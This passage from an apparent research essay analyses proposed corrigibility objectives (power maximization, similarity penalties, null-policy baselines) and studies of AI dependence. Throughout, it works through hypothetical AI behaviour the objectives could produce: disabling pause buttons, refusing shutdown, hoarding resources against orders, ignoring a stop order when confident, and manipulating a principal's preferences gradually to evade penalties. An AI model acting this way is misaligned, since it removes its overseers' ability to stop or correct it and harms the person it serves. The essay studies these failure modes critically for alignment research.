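where $d=y-x$ is the number of bits that the person would lose without the AI, and $\gamma$ is the AI's discount factor. For $d=10$, the limit on $p$ falls from about 9% to about 0.1%. For someone who never pauses the AI, the limit on $q$ falls to about one in 400,000. The paper's qualitative conclusion survives, since the AI still allows some pausing and almost no destruction. But a pause button that works only for people who leave the AI paused less than one step in a thousand is not much of a safeguard.

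In this formula, $d$ measures dependence. Each extra bit of $d$ roughly halves the amount of pausing the AI will permit, whether the bit comes from better service or from a skill the person has lost. So an AI that interprets for years while its principal forgets the language would gain a reason to disable the pause button, even if its service never improved.

### Saving power for later

Harms found a similar problem when he averaged value-based power over several points in time. An AI maximizing this average might refuse to shut down early, because shutting down would deprive all later versions of the principal of a powerful and obedient agent.

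Suppose that Alice's power is 60 points on any day when she has an obedient AI and 10 on any day when she doesn't. On the first of ten days, she may order the AI to shut down permanently. If the AI would obey, her power that day rises by 20. If she is certain to give the order, an AI that obeys scores

$$80+9\times10=170$$

over the ten days, while one that ignores this order and obeys all others scores 600. Obeying wins only if the chance that she gives the order is below about 4.4%. Like the AI with the two buttons, this one keeps its off switch for a principal who is unlikely to use it.

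Harms expected the same reasoning to make the AI hoard. If Alice orders it to spend her savings, it may decline because some later Alice might want them. Telling the AI that she won't want them doesn't help, because under the fixed $Q$, any later Alice could want anything. An early order that commits the AI to some use of the world's resources may also be permanent, however many later orders Alice gives to cancel it. Harms wasn't sure that this was entirely bad, since it would also stop a principal whose judgement had failed from undoing something good.

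Harms suggested giving the present most of the weight as a remedy. In the ten-day example, an AI that counted only the first day would obey, since 80 is more than 60. With a discount factor of zero, an AI using Heitzig and Potham's formula also leaves both buttons working. But an AI that disregards the future has no reason to teach anyone a language, because lessons take time now and help only later. The change that makes the AI willing to be switched off therefore removes its reason to leave its principal able to manage without it. He thought some weight on nearby moments might give better behaviour, but he didn't work out how much.

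### Depending on things that work

One can object that the principal's power is just as real when it depends on the AI. Nearly everything people can do today depends on things they couldn't replace themselves. Someone who flies to another continent can't repair the aircraft, but nobody concludes that they lack the power to travel. If the interpreter works 999 days in 1,000, the person who takes lessons gives up three quarters of their options on those 999 days to be better off on one.

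*Who's in Charge?*, the study of conversations with Claude, supports part of this view. It treats losing a skill as disempowering only if people need the skill to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on them. Its example is a navigator who forgets how to steer by the stars but gains satellite navigation. It also doesn't treat deference as disempowering in itself, since people can defer to others for good reasons.

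I find this persuasive for most skills, but a principal's AI, unlike an aircraft, can affect how much the principal knows about the alternatives to it. Its behaviour affects both columns of the table, and an influence objective gives much weight to only one of them. A traveller whose airline fails can book with another, but someone whose AI runs their finances, messages and news may need that same AI to find out that it has gone wrong and to find a replacement.

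This suggests a narrower test than self-sufficiency. A principal can safely forget how to navigate, keep accounts or perhaps even write, as long as they can tell when the AI is failing them, switch it off and get the help elsewhere. The study's standard gives this test some support, since noticing that an AI is wrong is part of seeing the world accurately.

It also matters whether the AI has bound itself to obey. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* assumes that people plan for the worst thing the AI hasn't ruled out, but it calculates their power from what the AI will actually do. If that calculation also used the worst case, the AI could raise the score only by making binding promises, and help it could withdraw at will would not count. The measure would then be closer to power that the principal owns, though a promise would still be useless if the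 AI broke down.

### Dependence in practice

Studies have found some evidence that people come to depend on existing AI systems. None of the systems studied was trained to maximize influence, so the results show what ordinary assistance can do but not what an influence objective would add.

*Who's in Charge?* appeared in January 2026 and covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. After a filter removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales. On the scale for reliance and dependency, "none" means that the person uses the AI as one tool among many. A mild case might be habitual checking. In a moderate case, the person has difficulty functioning without the AI, and in a severe case they can't get through the day without it. By Anthropic's figures, about one conversation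 in 150 was mild, one in 450 to 500 was moderate and one in 2,500 was severe.

The researchers defined disempowerment as having inaccurate beliefs, judging by values that aren't one's own, or acting against one's values. They didn't count dependence as disempowerment, and they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Severe potential for distorted action, where people hand over many decisions in different parts of life, occurred in about one conversation in 6,000. The potential for disempowerment rose with the severity of dependence, but this correlation doesn't show that one caused the other.

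One pattern in these conversations resembles the interpreter example. Over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, people asked for complete romantic messages, often with instructions on when to send them. They sent what the AI wrote with few or no changes, came back immediately for the next message, and didn't learn to write their own. Anthropic stresses that these users aren't passive victims, because they ask for the scripts and the AI obliges. An influence objective would probably not discourage this if the messages got the users what they wanted.

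The rates are low, but with a hundred million conversations a day, one in 2,500 would still be 40,000 conversations a day. Someone who can't get through the day without an AI presumably talks to it a lot, so a rate per conversation would overstate how common such people are. But a single conversation may show no sign of a dependence that has built up over months. The automatic ratings were within one level of a human rating more than 95% of the time, which is a loose standard on a scale with four levels.

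In a separate sample of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic doesn't know why. People may have changed how they use AI, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to work with or without an AI, then took the AI away without warning. In their first experiment, participants did 12 fraction problems and then three more on their own. For the first 12, some participants had a chatbot that already had the answers. They solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

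That comparison was probably biased against the AI group. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with weak arithmetic could pass this test by copying the chatbot's answers. The exclusions, which also covered an attention check, removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone but only 6 of the 191 who had the AI. A second experiment therefore tested everyone beforehand. Among its 585 remaining participants, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. A further experiment on reading comprehension also found that people performed worse after losing access to the AI.

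How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had the AI said they mainly asked it for answers, and this group later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the AI. The groups had similar scores on the initial test, but participants chose how to use the AI, so something else about them may explain the difference.

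These sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the final problems came immediately afterwards, so Liu and colleagues may have measured a brief loss of practice or motivation rather than a lasting loss of skill. But they cite two 2025 studies of ordinary learning. Barcaui found lasting harm to undergraduates' performance after AI-assisted coursework. Bastani and colleagues found that school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, and that a version designed to guide them reduced but did not remove the harm.

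In the first part of each of these experiments, the AI made people more successful. An influence measure taken then would have recorded a gain in power, and the harm showed up only when people were tested without the AI.

### Making the AI plan for its absence

Heitzig and Potham suggest that the AI should assume it may stop working at any step, with a failure rate above $1-\gamma$, or 1% per step for a discount factor of 0.99. At exactly 1%, about half of the discounted weight falls after the AI's permanent failure, which is more than enough for teaching to score higher in the language example. Even with simple averaging, a rate of about 0.34% per step is enough, because it puts more than a quarter of the weight on the time after the AI fails.

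The designer can set the failure rate higher than is realistic, so that even a reliable AI would have to plan as though it were unreliable. If the rate is too high, the AI will insist on language lessons when the person only wants to buy a train ticket. The AI might also prepare for its own failure by installing a second AI, which would satisfy the formula if the model treated the two failures as independent. But two copies of the same software could easily fail together, and the person would still not speak the language.

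Heitzig and Potham also describe a stronger assumption, that the AI may become corrupted and start to minimize human power. This covers a danger that the table leaves out, since a hostile interpreter that controls the person's money and messages could leave them with fewer than the two bits they keep when it merely breaks. An AI that planned for this would have a reason to avoid holding all of someone's passwords. It would also have a reason to provide a destroy button, as long as its corrupted self couldn't disable it. Planning for corruption looks like the most promising of the proposed changes because it reverses the incentive in the button example. Nobody seems to have tested it, and the result would depend on how well an AI can predict what a hostile version of itself would do.

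A designer could instead score the power that the principal would have without the AI. If this were the only score, the AI would always teach and never interpret. It would also have less reason to resist shutdown, since none of the power it counted would disappear with it. As a compromise, the designer could add the two columns with different weights. The calculation is the same as before, except that $f$ is a weight instead of a probability, so teaching again scores higher when the weight on power without the AI exceeds 25%. The AI then doesn't have to believe anything false about its own reliability.

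"Without the AI" has to mean that the AI is gone from now on. If it meant that the AI had never existed, nothing the AI did could change the score. But everything the AI has built, including any successor, would remain after it was gone, so the designer must decide which of those things count as the principal's own.

The unaided score could also serve as a minimum. Heitzig and Potham mention that an AI could help its principal in the ordinary way as long as total human power doesn't fall below its present level. If that rule were applied to power without the AI, the interpreter could serve a newcomer who knows four phrases, because the newcomer would still know them afterwards, but it could not let a fluent speaker's knowledge fade. This fits the case for dependable tools better than a duty to teach everyone everything, particularly if the minimum covers only the abilities needed to check,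 stop and replace the AI.

Rewarding the AI directly for the skills its principal keeps would require regularly testing the principal without the AI's help. Liu and colleagues favour AI systems that build long-term competence, and their results for people who asked for hints give the idea some support. But someone has to choose which skills to reward. An AI rewarded for good marks could concentrate on whatever is easiest to teach, or refuse to help so that the principal had to practise. It could also persuade the principal to care more about practising, and would then again be rewarded for changing what the principal wants.

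## Is there a baseline for preferences the AI has not manipulated?

To say that an AI changed what someone wants, one has to say what they would have wanted otherwise. Path-specific objectives and Harms's similarity penalty both need this comparison, and both can make it with the null policy, under which the AI does nothing. A reader of Harms's proposal asked what the world would be like under that policy. If a powerful AI suddenly did nothing, other people and machines would still shape what its principal wants.

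### Four cases for the null policy

Suppose an AI's reward is its power gain multiplied by the similarity, as Harms proposed.

Alice asks the AI to teach her ethics. Without lessons, there is a 10% chance that she will be a vegetarian in a year's time, and honest lessons would raise it to 40%. The divergence is

$$0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.1}+0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.9}\approx0.31\text{ nats}$$

so the similarity is 0.73 and the AI loses 27% of its reward. It would lose nothing if it chose its arguments so carefully that her chance of becoming a vegetarian stayed at 10%. The penalty therefore does more than discourage conversations about philosophy. If Alice insists on having one, it rewards the AI for rigging the conversation so that she doesn't change her mind.

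Next, a cult plans to send a recruiter to the palace. If the AI does nothing, there is a 90% chance that Alice will end up wanting to give the cult everything she owns. If the AI turns the recruiter away, the chance is 5%. The similarity is then about 0.14, so the AI loses 86% of its reward by protecting Alice. Harms agreed that his penalty has this effect, and added that the AI couldn't even let its principal use general tools, such as a fortress, for self-defence. In the extreme, the AI might manipulate Alice on the cult's behalf to achieve what the recruiter would have.

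The third case concerns changes the AI has already caused. Suppose it takes over Alice's paperwork and she uses the free time to learn to sail. She is now 70% likely to want to live by the sea, compared with 20% under the null policy, which gives a similarity of 0.56. If the AI brainwashed her into losing this interest, its reward would rise by about 79%, as long as her power stayed the same. Harms had already listed this as a possible result of his formula.

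In the last case, if Alice's AI did nothing, she would presumably switch it off and build another. If the new AI would probably change her values, her present AI gets a higher similarity by changing them in the same way. Harms noticed that this reasoning also applies to the new AI. If it had the same objective, it would be trying to match its own replacement. Each AI in the series would then have a reason to do whatever it expects the next one to do, whether that is leaving Alice alone or brainwashing her, and the penalty doesn't favour either outcome.

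### Freezing for a moment

Harms called his published version obviously inadequate and suggested a narrower baseline. In his thought experiment, the AI tosses a quantum coin every minute and has one chance in 10³⁰ of doing nothing for that minute. It then compares what Alice is likely to want if it acts normally with what she would want if the coin had just made it do nothing. The baseline is roughly what she wants now, without any influence the AI is having at this moment.

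This fixes the last two cases. Nobody replaces an AI for idling for a minute, so there is no replacement whose brainwashing the AI could copy. Since Alice's love of sailing is already part of the baseline, removing it would count as a shift.

It also makes the other two cases easier. A minute of an ethics lesson seldom changes anyone's values much, so the AI can teach. It can also build the fortress if she asks for one, because a minute of bricklaying barely changes what she wants at the end of that minute.

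The new baseline works less well in an emergency. Suppose the recruiter is about to show Alice a film that would convert her within the minute. If the AI froze, she would watch it, so the baseline is a converted Alice, and the AI incurs the full penalty for switching off the film. Once the film has converted her, the next minute's baseline includes her conversion, and the AI is penalized for quickly talking her out of it.

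### Many small shifts

The AI can teach slowly without losing much reward, but it can also manipulate slowly, because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift and small shifts therefore reduce the reward very little. In an earlier example, raising the probability that Alice wants to keep her palace from 50% to 90% gave a similarity of 0.69. If the AI makes the same change in *n* equal steps and each step is compared with the momentary baseline, the divergences add up to about 0.44/*n*. With 400 steps, one per minute, the total is 0.0011 nats. Even if the designer multiplied all 400 similarities together, the result would be 0.999, so the AI would lose only about 0.1% of its reward by changing Alice's mind over just under seven hours, compared with 31% if it did so at once.

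Whether the AI would do this depends on how much it cares about the future. Harms also considered rewarding it only for the principal's power in the present, and such an AI would gain nothing from a campaign whose benefits come hours later. But Alice's preferences can also shift a long way without the AI planning it, if the action that gives her slightly more power each minute keeps pushing them in the same direction. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes this kind of gradual change as a risk of systems that adapt to one user over a long time, since the user's preferences could come to reflect the systems' own objectives.

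Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limiting both the size of each step and the total. If $\theta_t$ stands for a person's preferences at step $t$, the AI may follow a policy $\pi$ only if

$$\Delta_t=d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)\le\delta_{\max}\quad\text{for every }t,\qquad\sum_t\Delta_t\le B$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the baseline policy, $d$ is a distance that the designer chooses, $\delta_{\max}$ is the limit at any one step and $B$ is the total budget. Because the baseline runs from the start, 400 small pushes in the same direction produce a large distance at the end.

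But the sum also counts a shift again at every step it lasts. If honest ethics lessons leave Alice permanently 30 percentage points from the baseline, they use up some of the budget at every later step, while manipulation that soon wears off uses much less. A baseline that runs from the start also brings back the problem of the recruiter. One could instead measure each minute's shift from the momentary baseline and add up the shifts in percentage points. Four hundred shifts of 0.1 points would then use as much of the budget as one shift of 40. This would catch the slow campaign but still treat a course in ethics and a course of propaganda alike.

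Kanwal and Tran let the baseline depend on the setting: it might be minimal intervention in some cases and a human tutor in education. If a tutor would also have raised Alice's chance of becoming a vegetarian to 40%, the AI's lessons incur no penalty. This seems sensible for teaching, but tutors differ, so whoever chooses the tutor also decides how much the AI may influence her.

### Eight ways to choose whose preferences count

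The question of which preferences to use arises even when nobody is manipulating anyone. *Choosing for changing selves I* gives the example of someone deciding whether to become a parent, who could go by their present values or by those parenthood would give them.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll and colleagues treat the problem mathematically. Their setting has the usual states $s$ and actions $a$, and adds the person's cognitive state $\theta$, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. What happens next depends on all three:

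$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

Each $\theta$ has its own reward function, so the same event can be good by the standards of someone's earlier self and bad by those of their later self. The natural course of $\theta$ is the one it would take under a policy of inaction, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$. A policy influences the person if it gives any other distribution:

$$\mathbb{P}(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi)\neq\mathbb{P}(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

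where $H$ is the number of steps. This definition covers good and bad influence alike. An objective for the AI must also specify which $\theta$ judges each step, and Carroll and colleagues compare eight options.

| Preferences that judge the AI | How the objective can fail |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards shifting them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy |
| Those they have at the end | Rewards any influence that leaves them approving of the result |
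| Those they had at the start | Can lock in those preferences, or serve them at the later person's expense |
| Those they would have had under inaction | Gives up on improving the natural course, and can still reward bad influence |
| Those of each moment, with no influence allowed | Often leaves inaction as the only option |
| Those of the moment, looking one step ahead | Still rewards some immediate influence, and makes the AI less capable |
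| One set that the designer considers correct | Requires a contested choice, and can still push the person away from that set |
| All the sets they could come to have, each with a veto | Often leaves inaction as the only option |

Initial preferences fail as a baseline, since even an AI judged by them can have a reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, though he would dislike the life. An AI judged by his initial preferences encourages him until he becomes one, and then keeps him writing poetry while he values every further step at −10. The AI isn't rewarded for changing what Derek wants, but it can't give him the life he asked for without doing so.

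Making the AI look only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem either. Clickbait gets an immediate response and only later makes people lose trust in a website, so an AI that ignores later effects always shows it. With a longer horizon, the AI would take the lost trust into account, but it would also have time to benefit from slower kinds of influence.

The objective in the last row is Carroll and colleagues' own. It allows a policy only if

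$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every }\theta$$

where $EU_\theta$ is the total reward the AI can expect by the standards of $\theta$. Among the policies that pass, the AI chooses one that can't be improved for any $\theta$ without making things worse for another. No possible version of the person then has a reason to wish that the AI had never acted.

The recruiter example shows how much the objectives that refer to inaction depend on that baseline. If every possible self has a veto, the converted Alice vetoes turning the recruiter away. If the AI may not influence her, it can't turn him away, because that would alter the natural course of her preferences. If the AI serves the preferences she would have had under inaction, it gives her property to the cult even if something else has kept the recruiter out.

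Carroll and colleagues use small invented examples, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. They assume that the AI knows exactly how a person's preferences change. This makes the result stronger, because the difficulty remains even with this knowledge. They admit that inaction is hard to define in practice, and recommend more caution about influence where inaction is especially hard to define.

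Kanwal and Tran reply that some influence is unavoidable, so designers should govern it instead of looking for a neutral objective. One of their rules is to check whether a person, with the preferences they have at the end, would endorse the whole course of events. On its own, this has the same problem as judging the AI by final preferences, since someone happily converted would endorse the conversion. But they combine it with the limits on influence and with a rule that the AI must not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs behind someone's preferences. That last rule can be applied without knowing what the person would otherwise have wanted. It would forbid lying to Alice about the cult, but it would still allow the AI to exploit her loneliness if it told her nothing false. Their proposal is a sketch that leaves the distances, limits and baseline for others to choose.

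### How a preference changed

The baselines above measure how far someone's preferences moved, but the cause of the change also matters. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes changes that an AI should follow from changes it might ignore. The AI should probably follow a person's later answers if they reflect well-formed preferences, but perhaps not if the person has stopped considering all the information in front of them. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* adds that an AI should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. An AI that kept Alice exactly on her baseline would often prevent legitimate changes.

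People's preferences can also be distorted without manipulation. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called such preferences adaptive, because they adjust to the available options through a process the person doesn't control, unlike wants that people reshape deliberately. Suppose Alice has no interest in travel only because the palace gates have always been locked. Under the null policy baseline, her lack of interest counts as her unmanipulated preference, so an AI is penalized if it opens the gates and she becomes interested in travel. Kanwal and Tran similarly concede that a baseline without intervention is inadequate where someone's preferences already reflect harms such as addiction or discrimination.

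Elster also thought that adaptive preferences tend to reverse when the missing option comes back, while preferences based on experience of both alternatives tend to last. This suggests that the AI could test Alice's preference without imagining a different history, by opening the gates and seeing whether she still wants to stay at home. The test works for wants produced by a lack of options, but a want produced by skilled persuasion might persist even after the gates are opened.

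Steven Lukes argued in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that shaping what people want is a way to exercise power over them, and perhaps the most effective way, because they then have no grievance. He accepted that this accusation needs evidence of what the people would otherwise have wanted or done. One of his examples was Matthew Crenson's study of two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago acted against air pollution in 1949, but Gary, which one steel company dominated, waited until 1962. Elster objected to part of Lukes's argument, because the fact that rulers benefit from their subjects' resignation doesn't show that the rulers caused it.

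A comparison between cities uses other people as its baseline instead of an imagined version of the same people. Researchers can do this for AI systems too, and random assignment helps with Elster's objection. Kanwal and Tran cite a study in which randomly chosen people gave up Facebook before the 2018 election in the United States. They followed the news less, became less politically polarized and reported greater well-being. Such a trial can show that a system is shifting its users' attitudes, but it measures an average effect, and an AI would need to know what its own principal would have wanted. These trials also become harder to run once nearly everyone has used similar systems for years.

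The *indifference criterion* avoids counterfactuals. As *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) explains it, influence is manipulative if it aims to be effective and isn't explained by the aim of revealing reasons to the other person. An AI that rigs Alice's ethics lessons is then manipulating her, and so is an AI that brainwashes her, even if its replacement would have done the same. However, it is hard to decide what an AI's influence aims at. On a strict reading, even good arguments would count as manipulation if the AI gives them to Alice only because they raise its reward.

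### Following present instructions

The reader who asked about the null policy also complained that corrigibility was supposed to spare designers from having to understand human values, but that the same problem had returned in trying to keep the AI from manipulating those values. Harms conceded that his formalism requires the AI to have at least a rough understanding of the principal's values to avoid disturbing them. He still thought an AI could acquire this understanding without designers specifying the values beforehand.

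Another reader suggested that a corrigible AI should follow its principal's current wishes, including wishes about what may influence the principal. If Alice wants the AI to teach her philosophy but protect her from recruiters, it does both, without needing a formula to distinguish the two kinds of influence.

Harms objected with an example about himself. On Monday he wants his Tuesday self to want to exercise, but he doesn't trust an AI to rearrange his neurons. An AI that serves his wants might rearrange them anyway, because he wants the result. Harms thought a corrigible AI should follow his instructions, even if his mistrust is unjustified. The reader replied that he would have mixed feelings in that situation, so the AI should ask him.

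But the AI asks only while it is unsure, and Harms pointed out that it may be sure even when the person is confused about what they want. Suppose the AI is 99.9% certain that the person would be glad of the change, and he is 20 times as likely to say no if he really doesn't want it as if he does. His refusal changes the odds from 999 to 1 to 999 to 20, so the AI is still 98% certain and goes ahead. Harms argued that such an AI would also ignore an order to shut down if it was confident enough that it knew better. He asked how the person's words, if they are only evidence, differ from his diary or from desires the AI reads directly from his brain. The reader largely agreed, and said this was why he preferred an AI that follows instructions and guesses as little as possible.

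Instructions are a better safeguard than guesses, but they come from preferences that someone may already have changed. If the recruiter changes Alice's preferences, her next instruction may be to invite him back. She could tell the AI in advance to ignore such an order. Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) discusses a similar arrangement, in which Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them not to release him however much he begs. An AI that follows Alice's earlier instruction can protect her from the recruiter, but it will also disobey her if she sincerely changes her mind.

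So the AI still has to tell manipulation from an ordinary change of mind, and another reader explained why errors in both directions are dangerous. If the AI mistakes a real change of mind for manipulation, the principal can no longer correct it. If it makes the opposite mistake, it can manipulate the principal without breaking its rules.

### An allowance of influence

A third proposal is to associate each instruction with a limited amount of influence on the principal's values. The AI considers the simple ways of carrying out a request and avoids those that would affect the principal's values unusually strongly or unusually little. When Alice asks about philosophy, for example, it neither steers her values nor takes special care to keep them unchanged. If it isn't sure how much influence she expects, it asks her.

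This handles the philosophy case better than Harms's penalty because the baseline is an ordinary lesson instead of a world without the AI. Harms found the idea promising but worried about how the AI would use the change it was allowed to make. He imagined a propagandist who gives resources to AIs that brainwash their principals into having certain values. Suppose Alice asks for ethics lessons, and the AI is therefore allowed 0.31 nats of change, as much as honest lessons would have caused. It could give lessons that don't change her mind, use all 0.31 nats to make her admire the propagandist, and then use the propagandist's resources to increase Alice's power.

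The AI therefore has to use its influence in a typical way as well as a typical amount, and someone has to define what is typical. Allowances could also add up, since a principal who makes a request every day would grant hundreds a year. A designer could set an overall limit, but would then have to decide how much a person may change in a year.

### Learning from examples

Harms trusted examples more than formulas. He proposed starting with a small set of familiar tasks and trying to identify everything that would count as manipulation in them, using conservative and uncontroversial examples. Developers would train the AI to be passive outside those tasks, then gradually extend what it may do. He expected early versions to learn many wrong lessons from the examples, but hoped that careful training would make them err on the side of caution.

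The reader who had raised the problem worried that the examples would mix different ideas of manipulation, leaving it to luck whether the AI learned a reasonable one. Harms accepted that they would be mixed at first, so he wanted uncontroversial cases.

Recent definitions suggest that the worry is justified. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that experts often define manipulation as influencing people to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) uses a list of features to build its dataset, including hidden intent, exploiting weaknesses and tailoring the influence to the individual. An action can count as manipulation without having all of them. Suppose a smoker agrees to let an AI show him a photograph of his daughter whenever he reaches for a cigarette. He knows exactly what the AI is doing and why, so this isn't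 manipulation on the first definition. But the AI chose the photograph because it works on him in particular, which could count as manipulation on the second.

Uncontroversial examples leave out the cases behind this disagreement, so they can't teach the AI how to resolve them. A reader gave the more extreme case of a sequence of images that rewrites a person's preferences. One AI might regard the changed preferences as damage to its principal, while another might regard them as the principal's new opinion. The two would behave identically in training until one of them could produce the images.

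Harms's approach was still untested in October 2025, when he told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that there were no benchmarks or training runs for an AI whose only goal is corrigibility. Training the AI to be passive in unfamiliar situations also brings back the null policy. If nobody thought to include recruiters in the training examples, the AI does nothing when one arrives at the palace.
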